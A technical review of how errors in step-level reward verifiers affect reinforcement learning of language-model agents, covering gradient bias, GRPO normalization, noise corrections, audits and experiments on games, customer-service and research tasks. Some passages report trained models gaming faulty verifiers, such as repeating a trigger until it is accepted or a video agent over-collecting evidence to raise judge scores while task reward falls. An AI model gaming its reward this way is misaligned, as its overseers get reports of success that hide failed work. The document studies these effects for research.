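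In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how large such effects can be in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert. They considered a policy that departs from the expert with probability $\epsilon$ per step on states the expert visits, and proved that its total loss over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by order $T^2\epsilon$. After its first mistake, the policy may be in a kind of state that it never saw in training, and may then go wrong at every remaining step. With 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, we would expect half a mistake per run if mistakes had no consequences, but about 11 if the first mistake made every later step wrong too.

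In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, which asks the expert what to do in the states that the learner itself reaches. The learner's shortfall relative to the expert then grows in proportion to $T\epsilon$, provided that a single mistake does limited damage. This is roughly true when the agent can recover from the mistake. In Sokoban, for example, an agent can recover from a detour but not from a jammed box.

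Yuan and colleagues note that training an agent on its own runs resembles DAgger, since the oracle scores states that the agent reaches during learning. The disagreement rate therefore has to be measured on the current policy's steps. A verifier that is 99% accurate on expert solutions may be much less accurate on the states a weak agent reaches.

The newer version of their method only partly meets this requirement. At each state the agent proposes four moves, and the environment carries out one with the highest score. All four can contribute to the update, but only the move carried out determines the next state. If an agent is right 90% of the time, at least one of four independent proposals is right 99.99% of the time. A training run of 50 steps would be free of mistakes 99.5% of the time, whereas the same agent proposing only one move per step would make at least one mistake in 99.5% of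 runs.

Training thus hardly covers the states that follow a mistake, though it covers those along good routes well. Yuan and colleagues list this shift as a limitation and say its effect may vary between tasks. A low disagreement rate during training is therefore weak evidence about how the verifier would judge the agent's recovery from errors.

### The case for step rewards despite the bias

An outcome reward has neither gap if the final check is exact, but a long task may hardly ever produce a success. Proposition 3 in the first version of the paper by Yuan and colleagues quantifies this with a simple model. An agent takes $T$ independent steps, each right with probability $p$, and succeeds only if all are right. One logit controls $p$ at every step, so the score function is $1-p$ for a right step and $-p$ for a wrong one.

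With an exact step reward, a right step earns 1 and contributes $1-p$, and this happens with probability $p$. With an outcome reward, only a perfect run earns anything. Its probability is $p^T$, and all $T$ of its steps contribute $1-p$. The expected updates are therefore

$$g_{\text{step}}=T\,p(1-p),\qquad g_{\text{outcome}}=T\,p^T(1-p).$$

| $p$ | $T$ | Step reward | Outcome reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
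| 0.9 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 4.5 | 0.026 | 175 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.6 |

An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 50-step task in one run out of 194. If GRPO compares runs in groups of eight, about 4% of the groups contain a success, and the agent learns nothing from the rest.

The step-level signal is so much stronger than the outcome signal that it can tolerate some verifier errors. The score function's magnitude is at most 0.9 in this model, so over 50 steps, a verifier with a 5% disagreement rate biases the update by at most 50 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 2.25. This leaves at least 2.25 of the original 4.5, which is still 87 times the outcome signal. Improvement is guaranteed only while the disagreement rate is below the agent's own error rate of 10%.

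When the agent reaches 99%, the step reward's lead shrinks to a factor of 1.6, and the disagreement rate has to be below 1%. In this model, then, an imperfect step verifier is most useful early in training, and a developer would benefit from moving towards outcome rewards as runs start to succeed.

The ratio of 175 shouldn't be taken as a speed-up. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which amplifies the signal from rare successes, and with very large groups this would cut the ratio to about 42. More importantly, a single mistake is fatal in the model. If the same agent could make up to five wrong steps out of 50 and still succeed, it would succeed 62% of the time, the outcome signal would rise to 0.83, and the ratio would fall to about 5. The model would also count a Sokoban detour as a mistake, even though the puzzle is still solvable. And because the model has only one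 parameter, an update can be too short or have the wrong sign, but it can't drift towards an unrelated habit. Systematic errors are dangerous in a real model because they can cause that drift.

Jia and colleagues prove that, given a fixed dataset with good coverage, learning from total rewards takes only polynomially more data, in the number of steps, than learning from step rewards. Their method fits a reward for each step so that the sums match the observed totals. The bound also depends on the coverage coefficient $C$, which here grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the result doesn't contradict the model as it seems to. In this example $C$ is 194, because a perfect policy would reach the end without a mistake 194 times as often as the agent that supplied the data.

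Their comparison also differs, because it is between seeing rewards one by one and seeing only their total. In a 50-step task that rewards only a perfect run, the individual rewards are 49 zeros followed by the outcome, so they add no information beyond the total. A Sudoku solver's step reward does add information, because it contains the solution, which no such record of rewards does.

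## How do training algorithms change the bias, and can it be corrected?

The bound $G\bar\epsilon$ applies to a plain policy gradient over a fixed distribution of states. Real training code also normalizes the scores, clips large changes and, in the third version of Verifiable Process Rewards, uses the verifier to choose which move the game continues with. Yuan and colleagues note in their appendix that the bound doesn't cover the combined effect of these operations. Each operation can increase or reduce the effect of a verifier error, and the normalization also cancels one of the proposed corrections.

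### Dividing by the standard deviation

With random errors, GRPO's normalization makes the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong actions $J/\tilde\sigma$, as *Rate or Fate?* shows, where $\tilde\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy scores. With exact scores the gap is $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and $p$ is the share of right actions. The fraction of the signal that survives the noise is therefore

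$$\alpha=J\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}.$$

Without the division, it would be $J$ for every $p$. The table shows the effect of 20% random flips, for which $J=0.6$.

| Share of right actions | Gap with exact scores | Gap with flips | Signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.20 | 60% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.37 | 41% |
| 99% | 10.05 | 1.48 | 15% |

Because the loss differs between states, even random errors with the same rates everywhere can change the direction of GRPO's total update. With exact scores, GRPO gives a state where the agent is right 99% of the time five times the weight of a state where it is right half the time. With the flips, the ratio falls to 1.2, so training shifts towards the harder states. This particular shift may be harmless, since the plain policy gradient weights all states equally.

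### One false rejection in a group of right moves

If an agent proposes four correct moves from the same state and the verifier scores them all accurately, each move gets an advantage of zero. If the verifier wrongly rejects one, GRPO gives that move an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others 0.58, much as it penalized the falsely rejected programs described earlier.

This can only happen if the verifier gives different scores to correct moves. A program that scores the move itself gives four identical moves the same score, so any error is shared by the whole group and cancels. A judge model that reads the agent's text may reject one of four identical moves because of how the agent worded it.

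Yuan and colleagues subtract the mean of each group's four scores, drop groups whose scores are all equal, and divide by the standard deviation across the rest of the batch. Dropping those groups doesn't change the sum of the contributions, because equal scores give zero advantages. But the algorithm averages over only the remaining tokens, so the update doesn't shrink as groups with unequal scores become rare.

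When the agent is good, many of the remaining groups may be there only because of verifier errors. If the agent is right 99% of the time and the verifier randomly rejects 2% of right moves, about 11% of groups of four moves have unequal scores, and in about two thirds of those, all four moves are right. The effects of these random errors cancel over many groups, but if the verifier always rejects the same right move, the agent learns to avoid it.

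False acceptances have the opposite effect on hard problems. If only one of 16 answers is accepted, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87. Budianu and Bejar point out in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown* that Maximum Likelihood RL, which gives rare successes extra weight, is even more sensitive to false acceptances. It gives each accepted answer a weight of $(N-K)/K$ when $K$ of $N$ answers are accepted, so a false acceptance that is the only one among 16 gets a weight of 15.

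### Clipping

PPO and GRPO often make several small updates from one batch. Clipping compares each token's current probability with its probability when the batch was sampled. If the limit is 20%, for example, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it has become more than 20% more likely, and a token with a negative advantage stops once it has become more than 20% less likely.

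On the first update from a batch, no probability has changed yet, so clipping has no effect on the bias. *Rate or Fate?* shows that for small steps, clipping affects only terms proportional to the square of the learning rate. Clipping limits how far one false score can move the policy, but a systematic error will produce the same false score in the next batch.

Egashira and colleagues repeated their arithmetic experiments with Dr. GRPO and with SAPO, which uses an adaptive form of clipping. The planted errors had much the same effects as before, except that Dr. GRPO with the numerical tolerance plateaued and then began to decline slightly after about 200 steps.

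### When the verifier chooses the next state

The bound compares two verifiers on the same states. But when the agent takes the best-scored of four proposed moves, the verifier also determines which states the agent sees next.

In the Sudoku cell, the agent picks the correct digit, A, with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. The faulty rule accepts both A and C. The table shows how often each digit ends up on the grid, with ties broken at random.

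| Digit | One proposal | Best of four, oracle | Best of four, faulty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 93.8% | 70.8% |
| B | 30% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| C | 20% | 2.5% | 28.3% |

Selecting with the oracle nearly eliminates C, while selecting with the rule makes C more common than it is without selection. Over ten cells like this one, the agent would avoid every such error 78% of the time with the oracle, 11% without selection and 4% with the rule.

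The bias now has two parts. Let a subscript show which distribution of states an update averages over, with $\hat d$ for the states chosen by the verifier in use and $d^*$ for those chosen by the oracle:

$$\hat g_{\hat d}-g^*_{d^*}=(\hat g_{\hat d}-g^*_{\hat d})+(g^*_{\hat d}-g^*_{d^*}).$$

The first part is still at most $G\bar\epsilon$, with the disagreement rate measured on the states actually visited. The second is at most $G$ times the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. That sum is 0.52 for the grids that follow this cell, while the disagreement rate in the cell itself is 0.2.

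False rejections can make some states rare in training. If the verifier rejects a correct move, the game can continue from that move only when the verifier accepts none of the four proposals, so the agent gets less practice in the states that follow.

This way of collecting states seems to help when the verifier is exact. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, success on Sokoban rose from 22.6% to 28.4% when they added both the selection and the comparison of moves from the same state. They did not test the two changes separately.

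### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and we know their rates, we can adjust the scores so that they are right on average. A noisy score $\tilde r$ has the average $\rho^++J\,r^*$, so the backward correction subtracts the false-positive rate and divides by $J$:

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{J}.$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, $J$ is 0.7. An accepted step then scores 0.9/0.7 = 1.286 and a rejected one −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. The averages come out right:

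- A right step averages 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1.
- A wrong step averages 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.

The correction also amplifies the noise. With rates of 0.4 and 0.5, $J$ is only 0.1, and the two possible scores are 6 and −4.

El Mansouri and colleagues applied this correction to Dr. GRPO, using the same models and random flips as in their school math experiments described earlier. The table shows the gain in final accuracy over uncorrected training.

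| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Gain, Qwen3-0.6B | Gain, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.7 points | 10.4 points |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 11.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 15.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 3.6 |

They also trained with two real reward models as verifiers and estimated the error rates on a separate calibration set. Gains on the math problems ranged from 2.3 to 6.7 points. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, accuracy rose from 9.0% to 10.5% for one model and from 8.55% to 8.68% for the other.

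Removing bias probably doesn't explain these gains. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels the $\rho^+$ in the formula, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. This is equivalent to using a larger learning rate and a weaker KL penalty. The AdamW optimizer rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients, which should cancel much of the increase in learning rate. Llama also finished as much as 5 points above its noise-free run, which a correction for noise can't explain. Uncorrected runs with a retuned learning rate and KL penalty would show how much of the gain comes from correcting for the verifier's errors.

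### Adjusting the variance for GRPO

In GRPO the backward correction has no effect at all, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor $1/J$ as well. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that exact scores would have had. They take the variance of the corrected scores and subtract the part caused by the flips:

$$Z=\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat r)-\frac{\bar r\,\rho^-(1-\rho^-)+(1-\bar r)\,\rho^+(1-\rho^+)}{J^2},$$

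where $\bar r$ is the mean corrected score. With 20% flips and 90% right answers, the corrected scores have a variance of 0.534, of which the flips account for 0.444. This leaves 0.09, the variance of exact scores.

The estimate works for a large sample, but $Z$ is computed from a small group of answers. In a group of 16 with one rejection, the same flip rate makes $Z$ negative. The algorithm replaces a negative $Z$ with a small positive constant, and dividing by the square root of that constant could make the advantages very large.

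With the adjustment, GRPO gained 2.2 points with random flips and 2.7 and 2.8 points with the two reward models. The same tables show roughly how much results vary by chance, because each setting includes a run with the backward correction alone, which should produce exactly the same advantages as no correction. These runs differed from the uncorrected ones by −0.3, −3.7 and +0.8 points. The paper takes the 3.7-point drop as evidence that the backward correction does harm without the variance adjustment, but its own algebra implies that the two runs differ only by chance. All three gains from the adjustment are positive, but none is clearly larger than this variation.

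### Why known rates can't correct the direction

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), by Cai, Wang and Liu among others, proposes both the backward correction and a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate. The forward correction reweights the score functions so that the expected update points in the same direction as the exact gradient. For example, it can give accepted steps a weight of $\rho^-$ and rejected steps a weight of $\rho^- - 1$. With the earlier rates, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. Right steps then have an average weight of 0 and wrong steps an average weight of −0.7, so the expected update is $Jg^*$.

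But the uncorrected scores also give $Jg^*$. The two weights differ by 1, as the original scores do, so the change only subtracts a baseline. More generally, a correction that uses only a yes/no score and fixed error rates can assign only two numbers, one to accepted steps and one to rejected steps. The difference between them sets the length of the expected update, and the rest is a baseline. Such a correction can make training faster or less noisy, but it can't correct the direction of a plain policy gradient.

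Cai and colleagues report that both corrections improved mathematical reasoning under artificial and real verifier noise, and that the forward version was more stable under heavier noise. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate, which is consistent with the algebra.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tested the forward correction on errors that depend on the question. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems, half of which had a wrong reference answer, and gave the algorithm the true error rates. Neither the forward correction nor any of four other modified algorithms, including ones with different clipping, beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all benchmarks. All of them ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct answers.

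A wrong reference answer makes the verifier reject every right answer and accept one particular wrong answer. Youden's index is therefore 1 on questions with a correct reference and zero or negative on the others. The average can be positive, but dividing by it does not stop the update from favouring the wrong answer on half of the questions.

The wrong references were also the model's own mistakes, so it could easily reproduce them. When all the references were wrong, the model earned 149% more reward during training than with correct ones. Its accuracy on MATH-500 ended 9 points lower, about the same as when training rewarded only the format of the answer. Earlier work using the same dataset had reported a smaller drop in accuracy, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the dataset's supposedly wrong answers were right.

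They also studied real annotation errors, using 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 62% of the examples by hand. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracies 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. The forward correction did not consistently improve results, and one model did much worse with it than with plain GRPO.

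Zhu and Kang did not test the method of El Mansouri and colleagues, but it has the same limitation because it uses one pair of error rates for all questions.

Another approach is to discard doubtful scores. Zhang, Shen and colleagues observed that a reward model's reliability depends on the reward it gives, so they filter out samples whose rewards may be unreliable (*Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, 2025). Filtering can remove errors that a constant factor can't, but it also discards some correct scores and can introduce its own bias because it selects by score.

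### Auditing a random sample of steps

Correcting systematic errors requires information about individual steps. Suppose the oracle is too expensive to run on every step but can score a random sample. Write $u=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ for the score function. The exact gradient can then be split into two averages:

$$g^*=\mathbb{E}[V^*u]=\mathbb{E}[\hat V u]+\mathbb{E}\big[(V^*-\hat V)\,u\big].$$

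The verifier in use gives us the first average from all $N$ steps. For the second, we only need the $m$ steps that the oracle has also scored:

$$\tilde g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V_i\,u_i+\frac1m\sum_{j\in\text{audit}}(V_j^*-\hat V_j)\,u_j .$$

Survey statisticians call this construction a difference estimator. It is unbiased for any pattern of errors as long as we choose the audited steps at random, so we don't need to know the error rates or what triggers the errors.

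In the Sudoku cell, the faulty rule gives an expected update of (0.15, −0.21, 0.06). The audit finds an error only when the agent plays C, and the audit's average correction is −0.2 times C's score function, or (0.10, 0.06, −0.16). Adding the two gives (0.25, −0.15, −0.10), which is the exact gradient.

The price is additional noise. The audit term is nonzero only on disputed steps, so its typical (root-mean-square) error is at most

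$$G\sqrt{\bar\epsilon/m}.$$

Auditing removes a bias of at most $G\bar\epsilon$. The limit on the noise it adds equals this limit when $m=1/\bar\epsilon$, the number of audits that finds one verifier error on average. At a disagreement rate of 2%, this takes 50 audits, and reducing the noise to a tenth of the limit on the bias takes 5,000. These audits can be spread over many updates because their noise averages out, whereas a systematic bias keeps shifting the policy in the same direction.

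We could also ignore the cheaper verifier and train only on the steps that the oracle has scored. With a good baseline, the variance of that estimate is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)/m$, where $p$ is the share of right steps. The variance of the audit term is roughly proportional to $\bar\epsilon/m$. (This assumes that disputed steps have score functions of typical length and that the cheaper verifier scores many more steps than the oracle.)

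If the agent is right 70% of the time and the non-oracle verifier disagrees with the oracle on 2% of steps, the two values are 0.21 and 0.02, so the audit needs about a tenth as many oracle scores for the same precision. If the agent is right 99% of the time, the values are 0.0099 and 0.02, and the non-oracle verifier adds more noise than it removes. It is useful only if it disagrees with the oracle less often than the agent makes mistakes, which is also the condition for guaranteed improvement.

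GRPO's normalization biases the audit-corrected estimate. If the oracle checks 5% of steps, each error it finds has to count 20 times, so a false positive gets a corrected reward of 1 − 20 = −19. If the other three rewards in the group are 1, dividing by the standard deviation turns the −19 into −1.73, the same value an ordinary rejection would get. Subtracting only the mean avoids this bias. The audit also can't correct which states are visited if the faulty verifier still decides which move to play.

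As a partial audit, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck answers that a rule has rejected. This provides a running estimate of the false-negative rate, but it can't reveal false positives because the model doesn't recheck accepted answers.

### Alternating with an exact verifier

Egashira and colleagues tested a simpler way to use a limited number of oracle scores. They trained on their faulty arithmetic verifiers but periodically switched to the exact one. Using the exact verifier once every 10 training steps was mostly enough to prevent the plateaus that some errors had caused, though training was still delayed. The same schedule only slowed the collapse caused by another error, but using the exact verifier once every 2 steps prevented it.

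Using the exact verifier for one step in ten leaves 90% of the average bias at a given policy, so the reduction in bias doesn't explain the success against plateaus. In most cases, the models kept producing the trigger until the faulty verifier accepted nearly everything. The steps that used it then had almost no effect, and the models learned from the exact steps alone. In the collapsing case, the faulty steps taught the models a way of answering that didn't work, and one exact step in ten wasn't enough to counteract this.

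An audit could spread the same number of oracle scores across all training steps. Each step had 256 answers, so the oracle could check about 26 in every step instead of all 256 in every tenth step. On average, this would remove the whole bias instead of a tenth of it, but it would make the updates noisier. Egashira and colleagues did not test this comparison, which would be most informative in the collapsing case, where alternation needed the oracle for half of all steps.

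## What happened when agents were trained with worse step verifiers?

The noise experiments described so far scored whole answers, and there is less evidence for agents. Yuan and colleagues trained agents with deliberately weakened step verifiers, and several other groups have trained agents with step rewards that were bound to contain errors. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey that appeared in October 2026, therefore goes too far when it says that training studies of agentic verification "do not yet exist". It relied on keyword searches up to September 2026 and acknowledges that it may miss work framed in other terms. However, none of the studies below varied a known disagreement rate over repeated training runs. That experiment would matter most, and nobody seems to have run it.

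### A weaker search in Tic-Tac-Toe

In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Yuan and colleagues varied the strength of the Tic-Tac-Toe verifier, which picks the best move by Monte Carlo tree search. The table shows the agent's average result when it moves first, where higher is better.

| Verifier used in training | Average result |
|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | −0.31 |
| 100 simulations per move | −0.48 |
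| 1,000 simulations | −0.13 |
| 10,000 simulations | −0.09 |

The agent kept about 80% of the gain when it was trained with a tenth of the default search, but with a hundredth it ended up worse than the untrained agent.

Some of the weak verifier's errors are probably random. If 100 simulations are spread evenly over nine opening moves, each move gets about 11 simulated games, and the standard error of its estimated value is roughly 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1. With 10,000 simulations it is about 0.03. But a short search explores few of the opponent's replies, so it can overrate traps that only a careless opponent would fall into, and it will tend to do so every time. Random errors mostly slow learning as long as Youden's index is positive. A result below the untrained agent's therefore points to systematic errors, or to errors on the few positions where a single move decides the game, though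 it could also be partly chance.

This test can't show whether performance falls in proportion to disagreement, because the paper gives no disagreement rates for the weaker searches. The first tenfold increase in simulations improved the result by 0.35 and the next by 0.04, but the number of simulations doesn't measure error. Even the strongest of the three verifiers isn't an exact oracle.

### Flipped labels in Sokoban

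The third version of the paper uses Sokoban instead of Tic-Tac-Toe, with a known error rate. Yuan and colleagues flipped each legal move's score between 1 and 0, independently and with a fixed probability. Illegal moves kept their score of −1.

| Labels | Youden's index | Success rate | Share of the clean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | | 5.2% | |
| Clean | 1.0 | 28.4% | 100% |
| 20% flipped | 0.6 | 14.6% | 41% |
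| 40% flipped | 0.2 | 16.8% | 50% |

Taken at face value, the results are far from linear. The first 20% of flips lowered the success rate by 13.8 points, and the next 20% did not lower it further. In the code-generation test described earlier, the share of the gain that remained was close to Youden's index. The same relationship here would have given success rates of about 19% with 20% of labels flipped and 10% with 40% flipped.

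The order of the two noisy runs may be due to chance. Each success rate is an average over five evaluations of 100 games, and based on the spread between those evaluations, the 2.2-point difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so playing more games with the same two agents could reverse it. The drop from clean labels to 20% flips is about seven standard errors, so evaluation noise can't explain it. But the spread covers only repeated evaluations of one trained agent, and a second training run might produce a very different success rate.

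These results don't conflict with the bound on the gradient bias, because that bound limits the error of a single idealized update, not the success rate after 100 real updates.

The flips also changed which positions the agents trained on, because the game continues from one of the best-scored of four proposals. Suppose half of an agent's proposals are right and the rest are legal but wrong. With clean labels, the move played is right 94% of the time. This falls to 76% with 20% flips and 59% with 40% flips. An agent trained on flipped labels therefore gets worse feedback but sees more of the positions that follow its own mistakes. Those positions also appear in the evaluation, where no oracle picks its moves. That might be why 40% flips did no worse than 20%. Training an agent with flipped rewards but selecting moves with clean labels would separate the two effects.

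Independent flips also imitate a faulty program poorly, because such a program would give the same move the same score each time it was proposed. If all four proposals are right, flipping each score with 20% probability gives them unequal scores 59% of the time. The Sokoban test is therefore closer to training with an inconsistent judge, and the Tic-Tac-Toe test is closer to training with a weak program.

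### Rewards that need no oracle

Yuan and colleagues also compared their exact step rewards with GRPO with a reward only for solving the puzzle, and with VinePPO. VinePPO estimates the chance of success at each visited state by letting the policy finish the game three times from there. All agents started from Qwen3-4B, and the table shows their success rates.

| Training | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
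|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Outcome reward | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
| Sampled continuations | 6.8% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Exact step reward | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |

In Sudoku, the sampled step rewards were worse than no step rewards. The agent trained on them filled 2.9% of the cells correctly, compared with 4.1% before training and 39% after training on outcomes. Sampled step rewards also did worse than outcome rewards in the first version of the paper, although that version used 100 continuations per state.

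A likely reason is that the untrained agent almost never finishes a puzzle. If its chance of success from some position is 1%, three continuations all fail 97% of the time, and the estimated value is zero. When one of them happens to succeed, the estimate jumps to 33%, and the move that led to the position gets credit for a lucky continuation. An outcome reward is also usually zero in this situation, but it is 1 only when the agent has solved the puzzle.

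The methods did not use equal amounts of computation. The method with exact step rewards follows 64 games and samples four proposals at every position, while GRPO plays 32 starting positions eight times each. Both produce 256 responses for the first move, but Yuan and colleagues did not match the totals after that. Scoring moves by sampling continuations takes the most computation. Scoring all the moves in a full 40-move Sudoku game this way would require about 2,400 extra moves. The oracles add almost no computation by comparison, since even the Sokoban search takes only about 1.1 seconds per update.

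The guided choice of positions explains only part of the advantage over outcome rewards, since the plainer version mentioned earlier still reached 22.6% on Sokoban. Both agents trained on flipped labels also finished above the 12.2% reached with outcome rewards, although the difference for the 20% run is within the evaluation noise. So on a task where the untrained agent rarely succeeds, training with a step verifier that mislabelled a fifth or more of the legal moves worked about as well as training with an exact check of the outcome.

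Yuan and colleagues mixed game training into 100 updates of math training to look for benefits outside the games. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks was 49.3% with math alone, 51.3% with outcome-rewarded games added, and 52.8% with step-rewarded games added. These gains are modest, and outcome rewards did better than step rewards on one of the seven benchmarks. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text commands, the success rates were 11.6%, 11.0% and 16.1%, in the same order. On WebShop, a simulated online store, all three agents completed less than 2% of the tasks.

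### An expert model as the oracle

In τ²-bench, an agent handles customer-service requests by talking to a simulated user and calling tools. No solver can compute the right reply to a customer, so Yuan and colleagues replaced the oracle with a stronger language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. At each state the agent reached, this model independently proposed three actions. The agent's own action scored 1 if it matched any of them, 0 if it was valid but matched none, and −1 if it was invalid. Tool calls had to match exactly after normalization, and another language model decided whether messages meant the same thing.

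This verifier will tend to reject good actions that the expert didn't propose. If three tool calls are equally good and the expert picks among them at random, its three proposals leave out a given call 30% of the time. The matching model can also find false matches or miss real ones. Nobody knows the total disagreement rate, because there is no exact oracle to compare with.

The agent, Qwen3-8B, trained on 27 airline and 61 retail tasks that the expert had solved in all four attempts. The table gives its success rate on other tasks, averaged over three attempts at each.

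| Tasks | Untrained | Outcome reward | Expert step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (23 tasks) | 26.1% | 34.8% | 46.4% |
| Retail (53) | 41.5% | 43.4% | 55.3% |
| Telecom, not seen in training (114) | 20.2% | 13.5% | 22.5% |

On airline and retail tasks, the flawed step rewards clearly beat the outcome reward. On telecom tasks, the agent trained with the expert did hardly better than the untrained one, succeeding in 77 of 342 attempts compared with 69. The untrained agent solved more telecom tasks in all three attempts, 8 compared with 5. The agent trained on the outcome reward did worst on both measures and solved no telecom task in all three attempts.

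The airline and retail gains can't be attributed only to tolerance for verifier errors. The expert is a stronger model, and during training it could see the user's hidden scenario, the evaluation criteria and a reference solution. Its scores pass some of that knowledge to the agent, much more than the outcome reward does. The two runs also used different variants of GRPO. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether imitating the expert directly would have worked as well.

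### A judge, fixed rules and gold evidence

Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing several verifiers on one agent task, in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on HotpotQA, whose questions require evidence from more than one document. One verifier matched the agent's evidence against the passages that the dataset marks as supporting each answer, which is as close to an exact step verifier as the task allows. They also tried fixed rules that don't use the marked passages, such as checking that a quotation occurs in its source, and a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, as a judge.

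| Rewards | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 46.8% |
| Gold evidence only | 47.3% |
| Outcome only | 57.7% |
| Outcome and judge | 58.3% |
| Outcome and fixed rules | 60.2% |
| Outcome and gold evidence | 61.4% |

Adding the judge to the outcome reward produced about 15% of the improvement that gold evidence did, and adding the rules produced about 67%. Without the outcome reward, even gold evidence was nearly useless. An agent can learn to find the right passages without learning to answer the question, and making the verifier more accurate would not fix that.

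The judge did better than the rules on MATH-Vision, a set of math problems with pictures. It reached 35.2%, compared with 34.5% for the rules and 33.2% for the outcome reward alone. The rules there check such things as whether the agent's crop of the image can be reproduced, but not whether the agent has read the picture correctly. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is why the judge came out ahead. They report scores without a spread, so differences of a point or less are weak evidence.

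Judges have had mixed results elsewhere too. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained agents to operate a computer and added a judge's step scores to the whole-trajectory reward. Success on test tasks fell by 1.7 points in the Chrome browser and 10.0 points in operating system tasks, but rose by 1.5 points in the presentation program Impress.

*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) covers agents that play Freeciv, a long turn-based strategy game. With a learned judge scoring every decision, the agents improved by 0.65 and 0.23 points per iteration on two further random seeds. With only a sparse reward from the game's own score, they improved by 1.13 and 0.80. When the judge's rating of the final position replaced the real final score, the agents got slightly worse.

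The Freeciv researchers also trained two judges on the same 3,592 pairs of examples, using game results as labels for one and GPT-5.6 Sol's preferences for the other. On a held-out set of hard comparisons ("trap pairs"), the judge trained on game results was right 61% of the time. The judge trained on preferences was right 39% of the time, which is worse than chance and equivalent to a negative Youden's index, although it was right on 76% of the ordinary comparisons.

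### Learned step rewards that helped

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, got better results from a learned reward by training it alongside the agent. Their reward model is a language model trained to score the agent's successful trajectories higher than its failed ones. An action's reward depends on how much more probable the action is under the reward model than under the agent's previous version. The agent's update combines this step reward with the outcome reward.

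Averaged over three random seeds, success rose from 77.4% with outcome rewards to 86.5% on WebShop, and from 86.3% to 91.7% on a Sokoban variant with images. These are each run's best scores on the validation tasks, so they somewhat overstate every method's performance.

In a smaller test with one seed, Liu and colleagues used the Sokoban environment's own step rewards instead of the learned ones. Success was 85.9% with outcome rewards alone, 87.5% with the environment's step rewards and 93.0% with the learned ones. The environment's rewards are exact, but they are mostly penalties for taking steps, so this result doesn't show that a learned verifier can beat a solver's exact assessment of each move. A penalty that is the same for every move in a state is only a baseline and doesn't distinguish good moves from bad ones.

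The step reward model in *RLAnything* (2026) also trains together with the agent, and its accuracy improved during training. *RLAnything* measured that accuracy against another language model's judgment of each step, so errors that the two models share would not show up.

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* compares outcome rewards with rewards from a learned process reward model for training data-analysis agents. The agent trained with step rewards reached 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, above the agent trained on outcomes alone. With outcome rewards, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell to about 0.12 after 200 steps and the reward stopped rising. With step rewards, entropy stayed near 0.18 and the reward kept rising. The reward model's errors evidently did less harm than having no step-level feedback, at least for the length of these runs.

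### When the step reward rises and the task reward falls

A step reward that helps at first can become harmful as training continues. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), researchers trained a video-editing agent using an outcome reward and a judge's score for each turn. After update 30, the judge's scores kept rising while the outcome reward declined. The agent had learned to keep calling tools to gather evidence, and it often stopped before committing to a final result.

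The judge may have been right about every turn, so the disagreement rate could have been low throughout. Looking at one more clip is often reasonable, but an agent that always does it runs out of turns.

The researchers fixed the problem by lowering the weight of the judge's scores to zero between updates 20 and 30. The agent then averaged 0.568 on the first three types of task, compared with 0.559 for outcome rewards alone. By this measure, the judge's scores had little lasting benefit but no longer hurt the agent's performance.

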